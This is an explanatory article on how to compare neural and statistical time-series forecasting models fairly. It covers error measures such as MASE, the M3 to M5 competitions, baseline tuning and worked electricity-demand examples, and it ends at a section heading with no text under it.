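# How to compare neural and statistical forecasting models fairly

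## The models, the error measures and the history of the dispute

A time series is a sequence of observations of a quantity in order of time, usually at equal intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or a city's hourly electricity demand. Time series forecasting is the prediction of future values from past ones. Statisticians and econometricians built the field, mostly using equations with a handful of parameters. Neural networks have thousands or millions of parameters, and many of the people who now use them for forecasting come from machine learning. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) describes practitioners who have a good background in data science but do not know the decades of earlier research on forecasting. The two traditions have since drawn closer, and the International Institute of Forecasters' *Forecasting* (2025), the Python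 edition of a standard textbook, has a chapter on neural networks. Researchers have disputed since the 1990s whether neural networks forecast better than the older equations.

### Origins, horizons and periods

The forecast origin is the last observation available when someone makes a forecast. The horizon is how many steps ahead the forecast reaches. The lookback window is the stretch of past values a model takes as input. The value *k* steps back is the value at lag *k*.

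An analyst comparing models splits the data by date into three periods. They fit each model on the training period, choose among versions of it on the validation period, and report its error on the test period, which comes last. With ten years of monthly data, they might fit on months 1 to 96, choose on months 97 to 108 and test on months 109 to 120.

In a fixed-origin test the analyst forecasts once, from month 108. This is weak evidence, because one strike or one cold winter can decide the result. A rolling-origin test moves the origin forward step by step. With a six-month horizon, monthly origins from month 108 to month 114 yield seven test forecasts instead of one. The analyst can refit the model at each origin or keep its parameters fixed. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that this set-up is prone to leakage, which means building or choosing a model with information that would not have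 been available when the forecast was made. Leakage is a risk because an observation in the test data at one origin becomes part of the training data at the next.

### Statistical baselines

A statistical baseline is a classical forecasting method that researchers compare newer models against. The simplest is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observation over the whole horizon. No method can do better if the series is a random walk, where each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle, so the forecast for next January is last January's figure. These methods are harder to beat than their simplicity suggests. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites a finding by Morlidge that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts did not improve on the naive forecast.

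Exponential smoothing averages the past with weights that shrink as observations get older. Tjøstheim (2025), in *Selected Topics in Time Series Forecasting*, gives the simplest version as

$$\hat{y}_{t+1} = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{y}_t$$

where $y_t$ is the latest observation, $\hat{y}_t$ the forecast made for it, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1 estimated from the data. With $\alpha = 0.3$, a forecast of 100 and an outcome of 110, the next forecast is 103. Unrolling the recursion gives the latest observation a weight of 0.3, the one before it 0.21, the one before that 0.147, and so on. Holt's extension adds a smoothed trend and Winters's a set of smoothed seasonal factors. ETS, short for error, trend and seasonal, is the family of all such models, and automatic ETS software fits several members and picks one.

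ARIMA, the autoregressive integrated moving average model, predicts the next value from a weighted sum of recent values and recent forecast errors. If the series drifts, the model works on differences between successive values, which removes the drift, and then adds the differences back up. The user has to settle three counts: how many past values (*p*), how many past errors (*q*) and how many rounds of differencing (*d*), with a second set for the seasonal part. Software now does this. In the Hyndman-Khandakar algorithm, which the online chapter *ARIMA models* outlines, statistical tests for drift fix the differencing, and the program then fits candidates by maximum likelihood and keeps the one with the lowest AICc. That score, the corrected Akaike information criterion, is

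$$\text{AICc} = -2\log L + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the training data under the fitted model, $k$ the number of parameters and $n$ the number of observations. Better fit lowers the score and every parameter raises it. On 60 observations, going from four parameters to eight adds about 10.1 to the penalty, so the larger model wins only if its fit term falls by more than that. By default the routine in R Documentation's *ARIMA {fable}* searches stepwise through the possible models, instead of trying them all, and allows at most six autoregressive and moving-average terms in total. All of this uses the training data alone, with no validation period.

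The Theta method removes the seasonal pattern from the series and fits a straight line to what is left. It then makes a second version of the deseasonalized series with every deviation from the line doubled. It extends the line and uses simple exponential smoothing to forecast the second version, then averages the two forecasts and restores the seasonal pattern. The result amounts to simple exponential smoothing plus a drift of half the line's slope.

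### Neural and pretrained forecasters

A neural forecaster is a neural network trained on the data at hand to predict future values of a time series. The researcher cuts the series into overlapping windows, each pairing a stretch of past values with the values that followed. A 120-month series with a lookback of 24 months and a horizon of 12 gives 85 windows. Training begins from random weights. The network produces forecasts for a batch of windows, a loss function such as the squared error measures how far off they are, and the training algorithm shifts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. One such update is a step, and one full pass over all the windows is an epoch. With batches of 32, the 85 windows take three steps per epoch, so 1,000 steps would go over this short series more than 300 times. On a large collection of series, the same 1,000 steps might not complete a single pass.

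Training has no natural end, and if it runs too long, the training error keeps falling while the error on later data starts to rise, because the network has begun to fit noise. Early stopping ends training when the error on the validation period has stopped improving. Patience is the number of checks without improvement that the researcher allows before stopping, and a checkpoint is a saved state of the network that the researcher can return to. The researcher also has to choose settings, including the number of layers, the length of the lookback window and the size of each weight update. A tuning trial is one training run with one choice of settings, done as part of the search for the best settings.

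Forecasting models also differ in whether they are local or global. A local model takes its parameters from one series, while a global model shares its parameters across many. An analyst who fits a local ARIMA to each of 1,000 products has 1,000 sets of coefficients, each estimated from one product's history. A global network has a single set of weights trained on windows from all the products, although, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, its input when forecasting one product is still that product's own past. The forecasting literature also calls global training cross-learning. Classical methods are usually local and modern neural forecasters usually global, so a comparison between them often tests both the type of model and the effect of sharing parameters. This is avoidable, because one can fit a linear autoregression globally, and the networks in the best-known early comparison were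 local.

Pretraining takes parameter sharing further. A pretrained forecaster, also called a time-series foundation model, is a neural network trained on many series and then applied to new ones with little or no further training. A Manning book chapter gives a small example using N-BEATS, a network of stacked blocks of fully connected layers. The network first trains for 1,000 steps on 1,428 monthly series, with a lookback window of 24 and a horizon of 12. The user then saves it, loads it for a different dataset and trains it for perhaps ten more steps.

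### Measuring the error

Forecast accuracy here means low forecast error on a stated measure; it has nothing to do with the share of correct classifications. Write $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the training data and $\hat{y}_{T+1},\dots,\hat{y}_{T+h}$ for forecasts of the next $h$ values. The mean absolute error and the mean squared error are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\left|y_{T+i}-\hat{y}_{T+i}\right| \qquad\qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{i=1}^{h}\left(y_{T+i}-\hat{y}_{T+i}\right)^2$$

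Squaring gives large errors more weight, and that can change which forecast scores better. The textbook chapter *Error measures* has an example in which demand alternates between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is a flat 11, and the other follows the zigzag but is always half a unit too low. The zigzag forecast is better on both measures, with an MAE of 0.5 against 1 and an MSE of 0.25 against 1. If demand in one of the months changes from 10 to 20, the zigzag forecast still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8, but the flat forecast has the lower MSE, 9 against 11.25.

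Both measures depend on the units of the series, so an average over many series mostly reflects the largest ones. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, to deal with this. It divides the MAE of the forecasts by the MAE that a naive forecast achieves on the training data:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{\dfrac{1}{T-m}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}\left|y_t-y_{t-m}\right|}$$

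For data without a season, $m$ is 1 and the denominator is the average change from one observation to the next. For seasonal data, $m$ is the length of the cycle (12 for monthly series) and the benchmark is the seasonal naive forecast.

To see how MASE works, suppose the training data are 10, 12, 11, 13, 12 and 14, and the next two values are 16 and 17. The absolute changes within the training data are 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, which average 1.6. A model that forecast 15 and 15 has errors of 1 and 2, so its MAE is 1.5 and its MASE is 1.5 / 1.6, or 0.94. The naive forecast from the same origin repeats the last training value, 14, for both periods. It has errors of 2 and 3, so its MAE is 2.5 and its MASE is 1.56.

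The naive forecast itself can have a MASE well above 1, because the denominator uses one-step forecasts within the training data, while the numerator may cover many steps ahead, where every method does worse. *Error measures* cites a study in which competitive methods had MASE values of 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data. A MASE above 1 therefore does not show that a model did worse than the naive forecast over the test period; to determine that, one has to score the naive forecast over that period too. The chapter adds that people often compute MASE wrongly, by putting the naive error from the test period in the denominator. In the example, this gives 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.60, for the same two forecasts.

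Much of the older literature reports the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE), which divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the outcome, and expresses the mean of these ratios as a percentage. Despite its name, sMAPE gives a larger error when a forecast is too low than when it is too high by the same amount. If the outcome is 10, a forecast of 9 has an error of 10.5% and a forecast of 11 has an error of 9.5%.

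### From M3 to M5

The two camps have argued largely through forecasting competitions, in which many methods forecast the same withheld data. The textbook chapter *Forecasting competitions* compares planning one to planning a randomised controlled trial in medicine. The best known are the M competitions, named after the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, who has organised them with colleagues since 1982. The latest episode described below dates from 2020, before pretrained forecasters came into use, so this history does not show how the methods rank today.

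The M3 competition, whose results appeared in 2000, used 3,003 series, mainly from business and economics. Theta won with an average sMAPE of 13.0%. The only neural network scored 14.1%, close to ARIMA's 14.0% and better than the 15.5% of Naive 2, a naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment. A single entry is little evidence about neural networks as a class. M3 did show, against the expectations of many statisticians, that simple methods could match or beat elaborate ones on short business series. Its data became a standard test set.

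Eighteen years later that test set produced the most cited result against neural forecasters. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, began with a failed attempt to replicate a 2017 article that claimed good forecasts of stock prices, which behave much like random walks. They asked its authors and then the journal's editor for details, but never received them. They also complained that papers proposing machine learning methods typically used a few series, looked one step ahead and included no simple benchmark. An earlier study by Ahmed and colleagues had compared eight machine learning methods on 1,045 of the longer monthly M3 series, but had left out statistical methods. Makridakis and colleagues used the same series and machine learning methods, and added two recurrent networks and eight statistical methods. They withheld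 the last 18 months of each series for testing.

One step ahead, ETS had an sMAPE of 7.12% and ARIMA 7.19%. The best networks were a Bayesian neural network, which places prior probabilities on its weights, at 8.17%, and a multilayer perceptron, the plainest kind of network, at 8.39%. Naive 2 scored 8.58%. The long short-term memory network or LSTM, a recurrent design intended to retain information over long stretches, managed only 11.67%. The study took the two best networks on to the full 18-month horizon, where they made forecasts by feeding each prediction back in as the next input:

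| Method | sMAPE, average over 18 months | MASE, average over 18 months | Computing time (naive = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 10.89% | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| Damped-trend smoothing | 11.02% | 0.92 | 2.1 |
| ETS | 11.26% | 0.92 | 57 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 11.26% | 0.97 | 1.6 |
| ARIMA | 11.28% | 0.89 | 74 |
| Holt's trend method | 11.51% | 0.94 | 1.8 |
| Bayesian neural network | 12.09% | 0.93 | 142 |
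| Multilayer perceptron | 12.29% | 0.96 | 246 |
| Naive 2 | 12.77% | 1.05 | 1.5 |

More elaborate ways of forecasting 18 months ahead did not make the networks more accurate. A perceptron with 18 outputs, one for each month, had an sMAPE of 13.49%, and 18 separate perceptrons had 12.77%.

According to the abstract, the statistical methods dominated on both measures at every horizon. The table supports this for sMAPE, except for Naive 2, but not fully for MASE, where the Bayesian network's score of 0.93 beats simple exponential smoothing and Holt's method and is 0.04 worse than the best score. It is safer to conclude that the best statistical methods won, by a clear margin on sMAPE and a small one on MASE, and that Theta took a fraction of the computing time.

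The design favoured each side in some respects. Makridakis and colleagues chose the data preparation that gave the perceptron its best results on the 18 test months, then used it for all the networks. This is leakage, but it favoured the networks, which still lost. Even with the preparation that gave its lowest sMAPE, 7.96%, the perceptron was less accurate than every statistical method except Naive 2.

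Other choices also put the networks at a disadvantage. Each network was local, meaning it was trained on a single series. With at most 126 months of history and one to five months of input, a perceptron had no more than 125 windows for fitting its weights. The recurrent networks used the same three months of input, six units and 500 training epochs for every series. The perceptron's only safeguard against overfitting was a cap of 500 iterations. Makridakis and colleagues suspected overfitting because the perceptron fitted the training data more closely than ARIMA did but forecast worse. They pointed out that ARIMA used AICc-style selection to limit overfitting, while the network had no equivalent rule for when to stop training. They also acknowledged that the outcome might reverse on longer or more nonlinear series.

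Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) recount a further objection in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, which presents a new comparison that includes deep learning. Commentators had objected that such studies did not use the advances that had transformed image recognition. The researchers reply that no mature public package for deep learning forecasts existed in early 2017, when they ran the experiments. Both points are fair, and they limit what the 2018 result shows. Small networks, each trained on one short monthly business series without a proper stopping rule, lost to well-automated statistical methods. The study did not test global networks, so citing it against them stretches the result.

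Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won the M4 competition, held in 2018 on 100,000 series, with a method that combined exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network. The method used separate smoothing parameters for each series to remove level and seasonality, then forecast what remained using a network with weights shared across series. Training adjusted the smoothing parameters and the network together. Smyl's sMAPE was close to 10% lower than that of the competition's benchmark, an average of three exponential smoothing methods. In M3, the best method had beaten the same benchmark by 4%. The runner-up in M4 used a machine learning algorithm to weight a combination of mostly statistical forecasts, and it also learned across series. None of the six entries that used machine learning alone beat the benchmark, and only one beat Naive 2.

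Each camp could find some support in the M4 results. Smyl's win showed that a network can add accuracy on business series when it learns from many series at once and smoothing equations handle level and seasonality. It did not show how much of the gain came from the network, global training or averaging many trained copies, because the competition tested each entry as a whole and did not vary its parts separately. Six entries were also not a fair sample of what machine learning could do. Makridakis and colleagues later wrote that no M4 participant had used a deep learning model, which is true only if Smyl's recurrent network counts as part of a hybrid and not as deep learning.

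In M5, two years later, competitors made point forecasts for 42,840 series of unit sales at Walmart, according to the organisers' account, *M5 accuracy competition* (2021). The series were arranged in a hierarchy from single products up to large regional totals, and competitors also had data on prices, promotions and the calendar. The leading entries used machine learning and beat all the statistical benchmarks, but most were not primarily neural. *Forecasting with trees* (2021) reports that gradient-boosted trees dominated the top ranks, especially in an implementation called LightGBM. A gradient-boosted model adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the trees before it. Some high-placed teams used deep networks.

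M5 was strong evidence that global machine learning models beat classical methods for retailers with thousands of related series and good data on prices and promotions. It was much weaker evidence about how neural networks compare with statistical methods. The winning models were mostly trees, and they used information that a plain ETS or seasonal naive forecast ignores, so their lead reflects the extra data as well as the algorithm. M3's short economic series had no such information, and there were far fewer related histories to learn from.

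## Choosing the question and the baselines

The M5 winners used extra data as well as a different algorithm. Whether this makes the contest unfair depends on what someone wants to learn from it. A retailer choosing a forecasting system has no reason to mind the extra data, but a researcher who wants to know whether trees are better than smoothing equations cannot tell from the result.

People who ask whether neural networks forecast better than statistical models may be asking any of three questions. The architecture question is whether one type of model is more accurate than another when everything else is equal. The best-use question is which method is most accurate when someone competent gets the most out of each. The deployment question is which method an organisation should run, given what it costs. These questions call for different comparison rules, and a comparison that answers one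 can mislead about another.

### An example with 300 electricity series

Take an invented case. A power company has hourly electricity demand for 300 districts over two years, or 17,520 hours per district. Every midnight it needs a forecast of the next 24 hours. An analyst trains on the first 70% of the hours (12,264, or 511 days), validates on the next 10% (1,752 hours, or 73 days) and tests on the last 20% (3,504 hours, or 146 days). One forecast per district per test day makes 146 × 300 = 43,800 forecasts, and at 24 hours each they yield 1,051,200 hourly errors. There are five contenders:

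| Contender | Learns from | What the analyst has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| ETS | one district at a time | seasonal period, length of history |
| ARIMA | one district at a time | seasonal period, length of history, range of orders to search |
| Combination | the ETS and ARIMA forecasts | weights, equal unless there is a reason |
| Linear model | one district at a time | lookback window, penalty on large weights |
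| Transformer | all 300 districts together | lookback window, layers, size of weight updates, when to stop |

The linear model computes each of its 24 forecasts as a weighted sum of the values in the lookback window, plus a constant. With a lookback of 336 hours (two weeks), it has 24 × 337 = 8,088 parameters per district. The transformer, a neural network that uses attention to calculate how much weight each part of the input gives to every other part, has 2 million parameters. With the same lookback, the training period contains 11,905 windows per district and about 3.6 million across all districts.

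### What to match and what to leave free

For the architecture question, the analyst has to match everything except the architecture across models: the input values, lookback window, training series, loss function, stopping rule and number of tuning trials.

The five models do not allow this. ETS summarizes a series' whole history in a few smoothed quantities, so it has no lookback window to match. The linear model has a window, but the model is local and the transformer is global. If the transformer wins, the reason could be attention or the data from the other 299 districts. Adding a sixth model, a linear one trained on all 300 districts, separates these explanations. Suppose the local linear model has a MASE of 0.80, the global linear model 0.76 and the transformer 0.74. The architecture then accounts for 0.02 of the transformer's improvement over the local linear model, and sharing parameters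 accounts for the other 0.04, which the analyst would otherwise have credited to the architecture.

*Do operators need deep learning to forecast shared-bike demand around metro stations?* (2026) describes a similar comparison with real data from Shanghai. Pang, Zhu and colleagues forecast hourly bike arrivals and departures around 342 stations with three deep networks, and ran each network with and without data on metro passengers, on the same test days. Switching networks changed the station-level error by at most 3%. Adding the metro data cut that error by 1–3% and the error for the citywide total by 10–34%. If they had introduced a new network and the metro data together, as papers often do, they could have credited the network with the whole gain. The data covered only 20 days during a COVID wave, which left 12 to 16 days for training. With more data, the choice of network might have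 mattered more.

The best-use question needs much less matching. Each method gets the same information when it forecasts, the same test and a comparable amount of effort. Preparation, lookback, loss function, combination and the choice between local and global training can differ, because choosing them well is part of using a method well. The transformer can therefore train on all 300 districts together. Restricting it to one district at a time would repeat the main handicap of the 2018 study by Makridakis and colleagues. ARIMA keeps its automatic order search, and if the transformer receives a calendar of public holidays, ARIMA may have it too. Effort is hard to match because an hour of an expert's time and an hour of computing are not directly comparable.

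For the deployment question, the analyst matches the working conditions: the midnight deadline, the available hardware, how often the company will retrain, and what a forecast error costs. The models can have unequal resources if they would in practice. Suppose each 1% reduction in error saves the company €2,000 a year, and the transformer costs €15,000 a year more than ARIMA to run and maintain. The transformer then has to reduce error by at least 7.5% to cover its extra cost. If it reduces error by only 3%, ARIMA is the better choice for deployment, even though the transformer wins on the best-use question.

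Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, point out that adopting an unnecessary pretrained forecaster adds graphics processors, latency and engineering work, while keeping a classical method that should have been replaced reduces accuracy. To weigh these risks, the comparison has to include whatever the organisation would otherwise use. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) does this for a marketplace's data. Its baselines include a seasonal naive forecast with drift, which has been in companies' business software for decades and is listed as forecasting method 2 in Oracle's JD Edwards system.

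Naive methods, Theta and simple smoothing take less compute than neural models, but ARIMA often does not. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026), an automatic ARIMA search took a median of 54 times as long per series as a forecast from a pretrained model. The factor ranged from 5 on weekly series to 2,689 on hourly weather data, because the search slows down as series and seasonal periods get longer. ARIMA also ranked below a Theta baseline that took about a hundredth of the time. These times exclude pretraining, which is right for a company that downloads a finished model but would be wrong in a study of how efficiently each approach learns.

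### What makes a statistical baseline strong

A weak baseline can make almost any network look good. An earlier study, partly by the same team as the Shanghai experiment, applied a graph network with metro data to the same raw records and reported errors 24–35% lower than those of a historical average. Pang and colleagues split the data the same way but replaced the historical average with a tuned statistical method. Its errors were 16–41% lower than those published for the network. The error measure was total absolute error divided by total demand.

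Their method takes the mean for the same hour on earlier days of the same type (weekday or weekend), giving recent days more weight. It then pulls each station's daily pattern towards the citywide pattern and scales the result by how busy the station has been lately. The pull is stronger for stations with fewer trips. In an example they give, a station with 20 trips an hour keeps 86% of its own pattern, while one with 0.2 trips an hour keeps 6%. The method has five settings and uses no metro data.

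In the electricity example, the first choice to get right is the seasonal period. Hourly demand has a daily cycle of 24 hours and a weekly cycle of 168. Suppose a district uses 100 megawatt-hours in every weekday hour and 80 in every weekend hour. A seasonal naive forecast with a period of 24 copies the previous day, so it is wrong by 20 megawatt-hours in every hour of Saturday and Monday. Those days make up about 42 of the 146 test days, and the average absolute error over a week is 40 / 7, or 5.7 megawatt-hours. With a period of 168, the error is zero. Real demand is noisier, and a weekly forecast is also wrong a week after a public holiday, because it copies the holiday's demand. A network with a two-week lookback has the previous weekend in its input, so comparing it with a baseline that has only a daily period mostly measures the value of knowing the day of the week.

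The data also have a yearly cycle of 8,760 hours. The training period covers 1.4 cycles, too few for any of the five models to tell a yearly pattern from a chance difference between one winter and the next.

#### Enough history

Automatic ARIMA is slow on long hourly series, so researchers sometimes fit it only to recent data. Jerome and Simon, for instance, fit ETS and ARIMA to at most the last 200 values, with a seasonal period of at most 24. In the electricity example, 200 hours are 8.3 days, or 1.6% of a district's training data. Shortening the series this much changes what ARIMA can do.

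A series of 200 values is too short to model the weekly cycle reliably. Only 32 of the values have a counterpart a week earlier, so a model of week-on-week changes has 32 observations. An autoregression using a full week of lags would have to estimate 168 coefficients from 32 equations, which have no unique solution. The full training period would provide 12,096 equations. With 200 values, the analyst has to use the daily period instead, which leads to errors on Saturdays and Mondays. ARIMA can blend several recent days instead of copying the last one, but this only spreads the errors over more days, because a daily model can't distinguish a Saturday from a Tuesday.

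The remaining coefficients also become less precise. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the number of observations, so fitting on 200 values instead of 12,264 makes them nearly eight times as large. A single public holiday in the window makes up an eighth of the data. The transformer trains on 3.7 million values, so if it forecasts better under these conditions, the analyst has learned little about ARIMA.

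*Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a simulation study, gives some idea of how many seasonal cycles are enough. It compares classical methods with TimesFM-3, a pretrained forecaster from Google, on artificial series with a season of 12. Automatic ARIMA and ETS failed worst with 24 values, or two cycles, when they chose seasonal models that cannot be estimated reliably from so little data. With four or more cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on data from seasonal ARIMA processes. Such data suit ARIMA perfectly, so a lead that large will not carry over to real demand. The failure with two cycles is a better guide, and 200 hours of data contain only 1.2 weekly cycles.

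Four weekly cycles are 672 hours of data and eight are 1,344, still a small part of the training period. If a seasonal period of 168 hours makes ARIMA too slow, the analyst can model the weekly pattern with sine and cosine terms and use ARIMA only for the short-term deviations from it. More history is not always better, because demand from 18 months ago may be misleading if a large factory has since closed. The length of history is a setting to choose on the validation period, like the transformer's lookback window.

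#### A wide order search

The accuracy of automatic ARIMA depends on the range of models it searches. The usual routines stop at about five non-seasonal lags, a limit that made sense for short monthly series and slow computers. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, found that this limit had made classical methods look much worse than they are on the long series common in machine learning benchmarks.

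Their alternative, Auto-AR, drops the moving-average part of ARIMA and keeps only the weighted sum of past values. As in automatic ARIMA, a statistical test first settles the differencing. Auto-AR then picks the number of lags, usually up to 512, with the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC} = -2\log L + k\log n$$

where the symbols have the same meaning as in AICc. With 12,264 observations, each extra lag has to lower the first term by more than 9.4 to be worth including, while AICc would ask for only about 2. The last step fits the chosen model by maximum likelihood on a graphics processor.

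Xu and colleagues tested it on seven datasets at four horizons each, and set it beside pretrained forecasters that date from 2023 and 2024:

| Model | Parameters | Average root mean squared error | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTM (A), pretrained | 5 million | 0.538 | 2.21 |
| MOMENT, pretrained | 385 million | 0.550 | 5.14 |
| Auto-AR | 513 | 0.551 | 5.45 |
| GPT4TS, pretrained | 87 million | 0.555 | 6.70 |
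| TimesFM, pretrained, no further training | 200 million | 0.574 | 7.38 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 10 | 0.896 | 12.82 |

In their introduction, Xu and colleagues write that tuned autoregression matches or outperforms every open-source pretrained forecaster. This slightly overstates the result, since TTM (A) has a 2.4% lower error and a much better rank. The gap between the two classical methods is more striking, because Auto-AR is a restricted form of ARIMA, yet its error is 38% below that of Auto-ARIMA. A researcher who used the standard package, Auto-ARIMA, would have concluded that classical methods could not compete on these data, while one who used Auto-AR would have found them nearly as good as the best pretrained model.

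Besides having a longer lookback than Auto-ARIMA, Auto-AR is a global model. Its largest version uses the same 512 lag weights and constant for every series in a dataset, even if there are hundreds. The Auto-ARIMA scores came from an earlier study that fitted each series separately. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to long lookbacks, but this table does not separate the effect of the lookback from that of global fitting. In the electricity example, Auto-AR could serve as the global linear model needed for the architecture question.

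#### Combining methods

Averaging the ETS and ARIMA forecasts costs almost nothing once both exist. If ETS forecasts 104, ARIMA forecasts 97 and demand turns out to be 100, the errors are 4 and −3, and the average is off by only 0.5. In general, if two unbiased forecasts have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the error variance of their average is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

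If two methods have the same error variance σ² and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the average of their forecasts has an error variance of 0.8σ², so the typical error falls by about 11%. The gain disappears if one method is much worse. With the same correlation and typical errors of 10 and 20, the average has a typical error of 13.6, so the analyst would do better to use the first method alone.

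The M4 benchmark was a combination of statistical methods, and a serious comparison should use a baseline at least as strong. If the statistical entry is a combination, the neural entry may also be one, such as an average of several transformers trained from different random starting weights.

### Linear models against transformers

A tuned linear model is the most recent of these baselines to become standard. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, made it standard in 2023. A series of papers had by then reported ever better results from transformers on long-horizon forecasting, where a model might predict the next 720 hours at once.

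Zeng and colleagues noticed a difference in how the models reached the horizon. The classical and recurrent baselines in those papers forecast one step, fed the forecast back in as input, and repeated this hundreds of times, so that their errors built up. The newer transformers produced the whole horizon in one go. The papers had credited attention with an improvement that might have come from direct forecasting. To find out, Zeng and colleagues built the simplest direct forecaster they could,

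$$\hat{y} = W x$$

where $x$ holds the $L$ values of the lookback window, $\hat{y}$ the $T$ forecasts, and $W$ is a table of $T \times L$ weights. The seasonal naive forecast is a special case. In the electricity example, giving a weight of 1 to the value 168 hours before each target and 0 to all the others reproduces it exactly, provided that the lookback is at least 168 hours.

"Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?" tested a simple linear model and two variants of it. DLinear splits the input into a moving average and a remainder and applies separate weights to each, while NLinear subtracts the last value from the input and adds it back to the forecast. On nine datasets covering electricity, traffic, weather, exchange rates and influenza, the best linear model beat four transformers, mostly by 20–50%. On exchange rates, repeating the last value had an error around 45%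 lower than the transformers'. Longer lookback windows improved the linear models but either didn't help the transformers or made them worse.

This was good evidence against those four transformers and the claim that attention explained their earlier success. It was weaker evidence about transformers in general. Zeng and colleagues copied most of the transformer scores from an earlier paper, so nobody had retuned these networks for the new comparison. Later designs have done better. *How Biased is Time Series Forecasting* (2025) argues that researchers should tune the lookback window as carefully as any other setting. In its experiments, PatchTST, a transformer that processes each series separately in short segments, was again among the best models on the standard benchmarks.

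The success of DLinear and NLinear led to further linear designs, including RLinear, which rescales each input window, and FITS, which works with frequencies. Each appeared as an improvement on the last. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, proved that they are nearly all the same model. For DLinear the proof takes one line. Write the moving average of the input as $Dx$, where $D$ is a fixed matrix, and let $B$ and $C$ be the weights on the remainder and on the moving average:

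$$\hat{y} = B(x - Dx) + C\,Dx + b = (B - BD + CD)\,x + b$$

The expression in brackets is a matrix, so every DLinear model is an ordinary linear regression. Every linear regression is also a DLinear model, because setting $B$ and $C$ both equal to any matrix $A$ gives $Ax + b$. FITS is equivalent too, if the lookback is at least the horizon minus two and its optional frequency filter is off. NLinear is a linear regression in which the weights behind each forecast must sum to one, so raising every past value by 10 raises the forecast by 10. RLinear has the same constraint and also multiplies the constant $b$ by the standard deviation of the window.

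Linear regression with squared error has a single best solution on the training data, which one can compute directly without gradual training. Toner and Darlow found that the variants moved towards this solution as they trained, and that the direct solution forecast better in 23 of 32 combinations of dataset and horizon. A comparison that lists DLinear, NLinear, RLinear and FITS as four baselines is therefore closer to having one baseline trained in four slightly different ways.

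The cases where the direct solution lost are useful too. On exchange rates 720 days ahead, its mean squared error was 1.39, against 0.72 for the same regression trained step by step with early stopping. The exchange-rate dataset is small, and the direct solution had fitted its noise. Ridge regression is the usual protection against this. It chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - W x_i - b\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2$$

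where the sum runs over the training windows and a larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights closer to zero. For each district, the analyst could try five lookbacks and six values of $\lambda$ and keep the pair with the lowest validation error. That makes 30 tuning trials, each of which solves a system of equations instead of running through epochs of training.

Such tuning can make a baseline much harder to beat. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* reports that a carefully tuned plain linear regression outperforms iTransformer, a well-known transformer, and the pretrained forecaster Chronos Base on GIFT-Eval, a large public benchmark. Newer pretrained forecasters are stronger than Chronos Base, so this result does not show how linear regression compares with the best current models. But it does mean that beating DLinear or seasonal naive on GIFT-Eval is not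 much of an achievement.

### Data that flatter simple methods

*Seeking SOTA* (Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2026) attributes the linear model's strong results to the data rather than to a fault in the networks. The nine datasets in the Zeng study became the standard test for long-horizon forecasting, and most of them record quantities such as electricity use, road traffic and weather, which follow strong daily, weekly or yearly cycles. These cycles continue almost unchanged from the training period into the test period, so an autoregression with enough lags can capture them. That leaves more flexible models little room to improve, and papers present differences in the third decimal place as progress.

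They support this with errors on four datasets of load and oil temperature from electrical transformers (the equipment, not the network). Here are the mean squared errors on two of them, at the shortest and longest horizons:

| Model | Hourly data, 96 steps | Hourly data, 720 steps | 15-minute data, 96 steps | 15-minute data, 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-AR | 0.357 | 0.422 | 0.299 | 0.426 |
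| TimeMixer++ (2025) | 0.361 | 0.467 | 0.310 | 0.440 |
| iTransformer (2024) | 0.386 | 0.503 | 0.334 | 0.491 |
| PatchTST (2022) | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.352 | 0.462 |
| TTM (A), pretrained (2024) | 0.363 | 0.442 | 0.283 | 0.393 |

Auto-AR beats every network here on the hourly data, and everything except TTM on the 15-minute data. However, the researchers took most of the neural scores from other papers without rerunning the models, which is risky because scores for the same model can differ widely between implementations. Their compilation includes three sets of scores for DLinear. On the second hourly dataset at 720 steps, these are 0.605 in the original publication, 0.839 in another group's version and 0.743 in their own, so the highest is 39% above the lowest. Given that variation, the table shows that autoregression belongs in the comparison, but it cannot establish a ranking.

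Saqur and colleagues want every paper on a deep network to include naive and classical baselines with the correct seasonal periods and a properly tuned ARIMA, which is hard to argue with. They also want new benchmarks with sudden breaks, changing volatility and less regular behaviour, but whether these are needed depends on the question. Strongly periodic data are a poor test of what transformers can learn that a linear model cannot, so a draw on them is uninformative for that purpose. But the power company's demand really is periodic, so periodic data are the right test for its decision, and if the models draw, it should use the one that costs less to run. It should not expect the result to hold for exchange rates.

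### Networks left at their defaults

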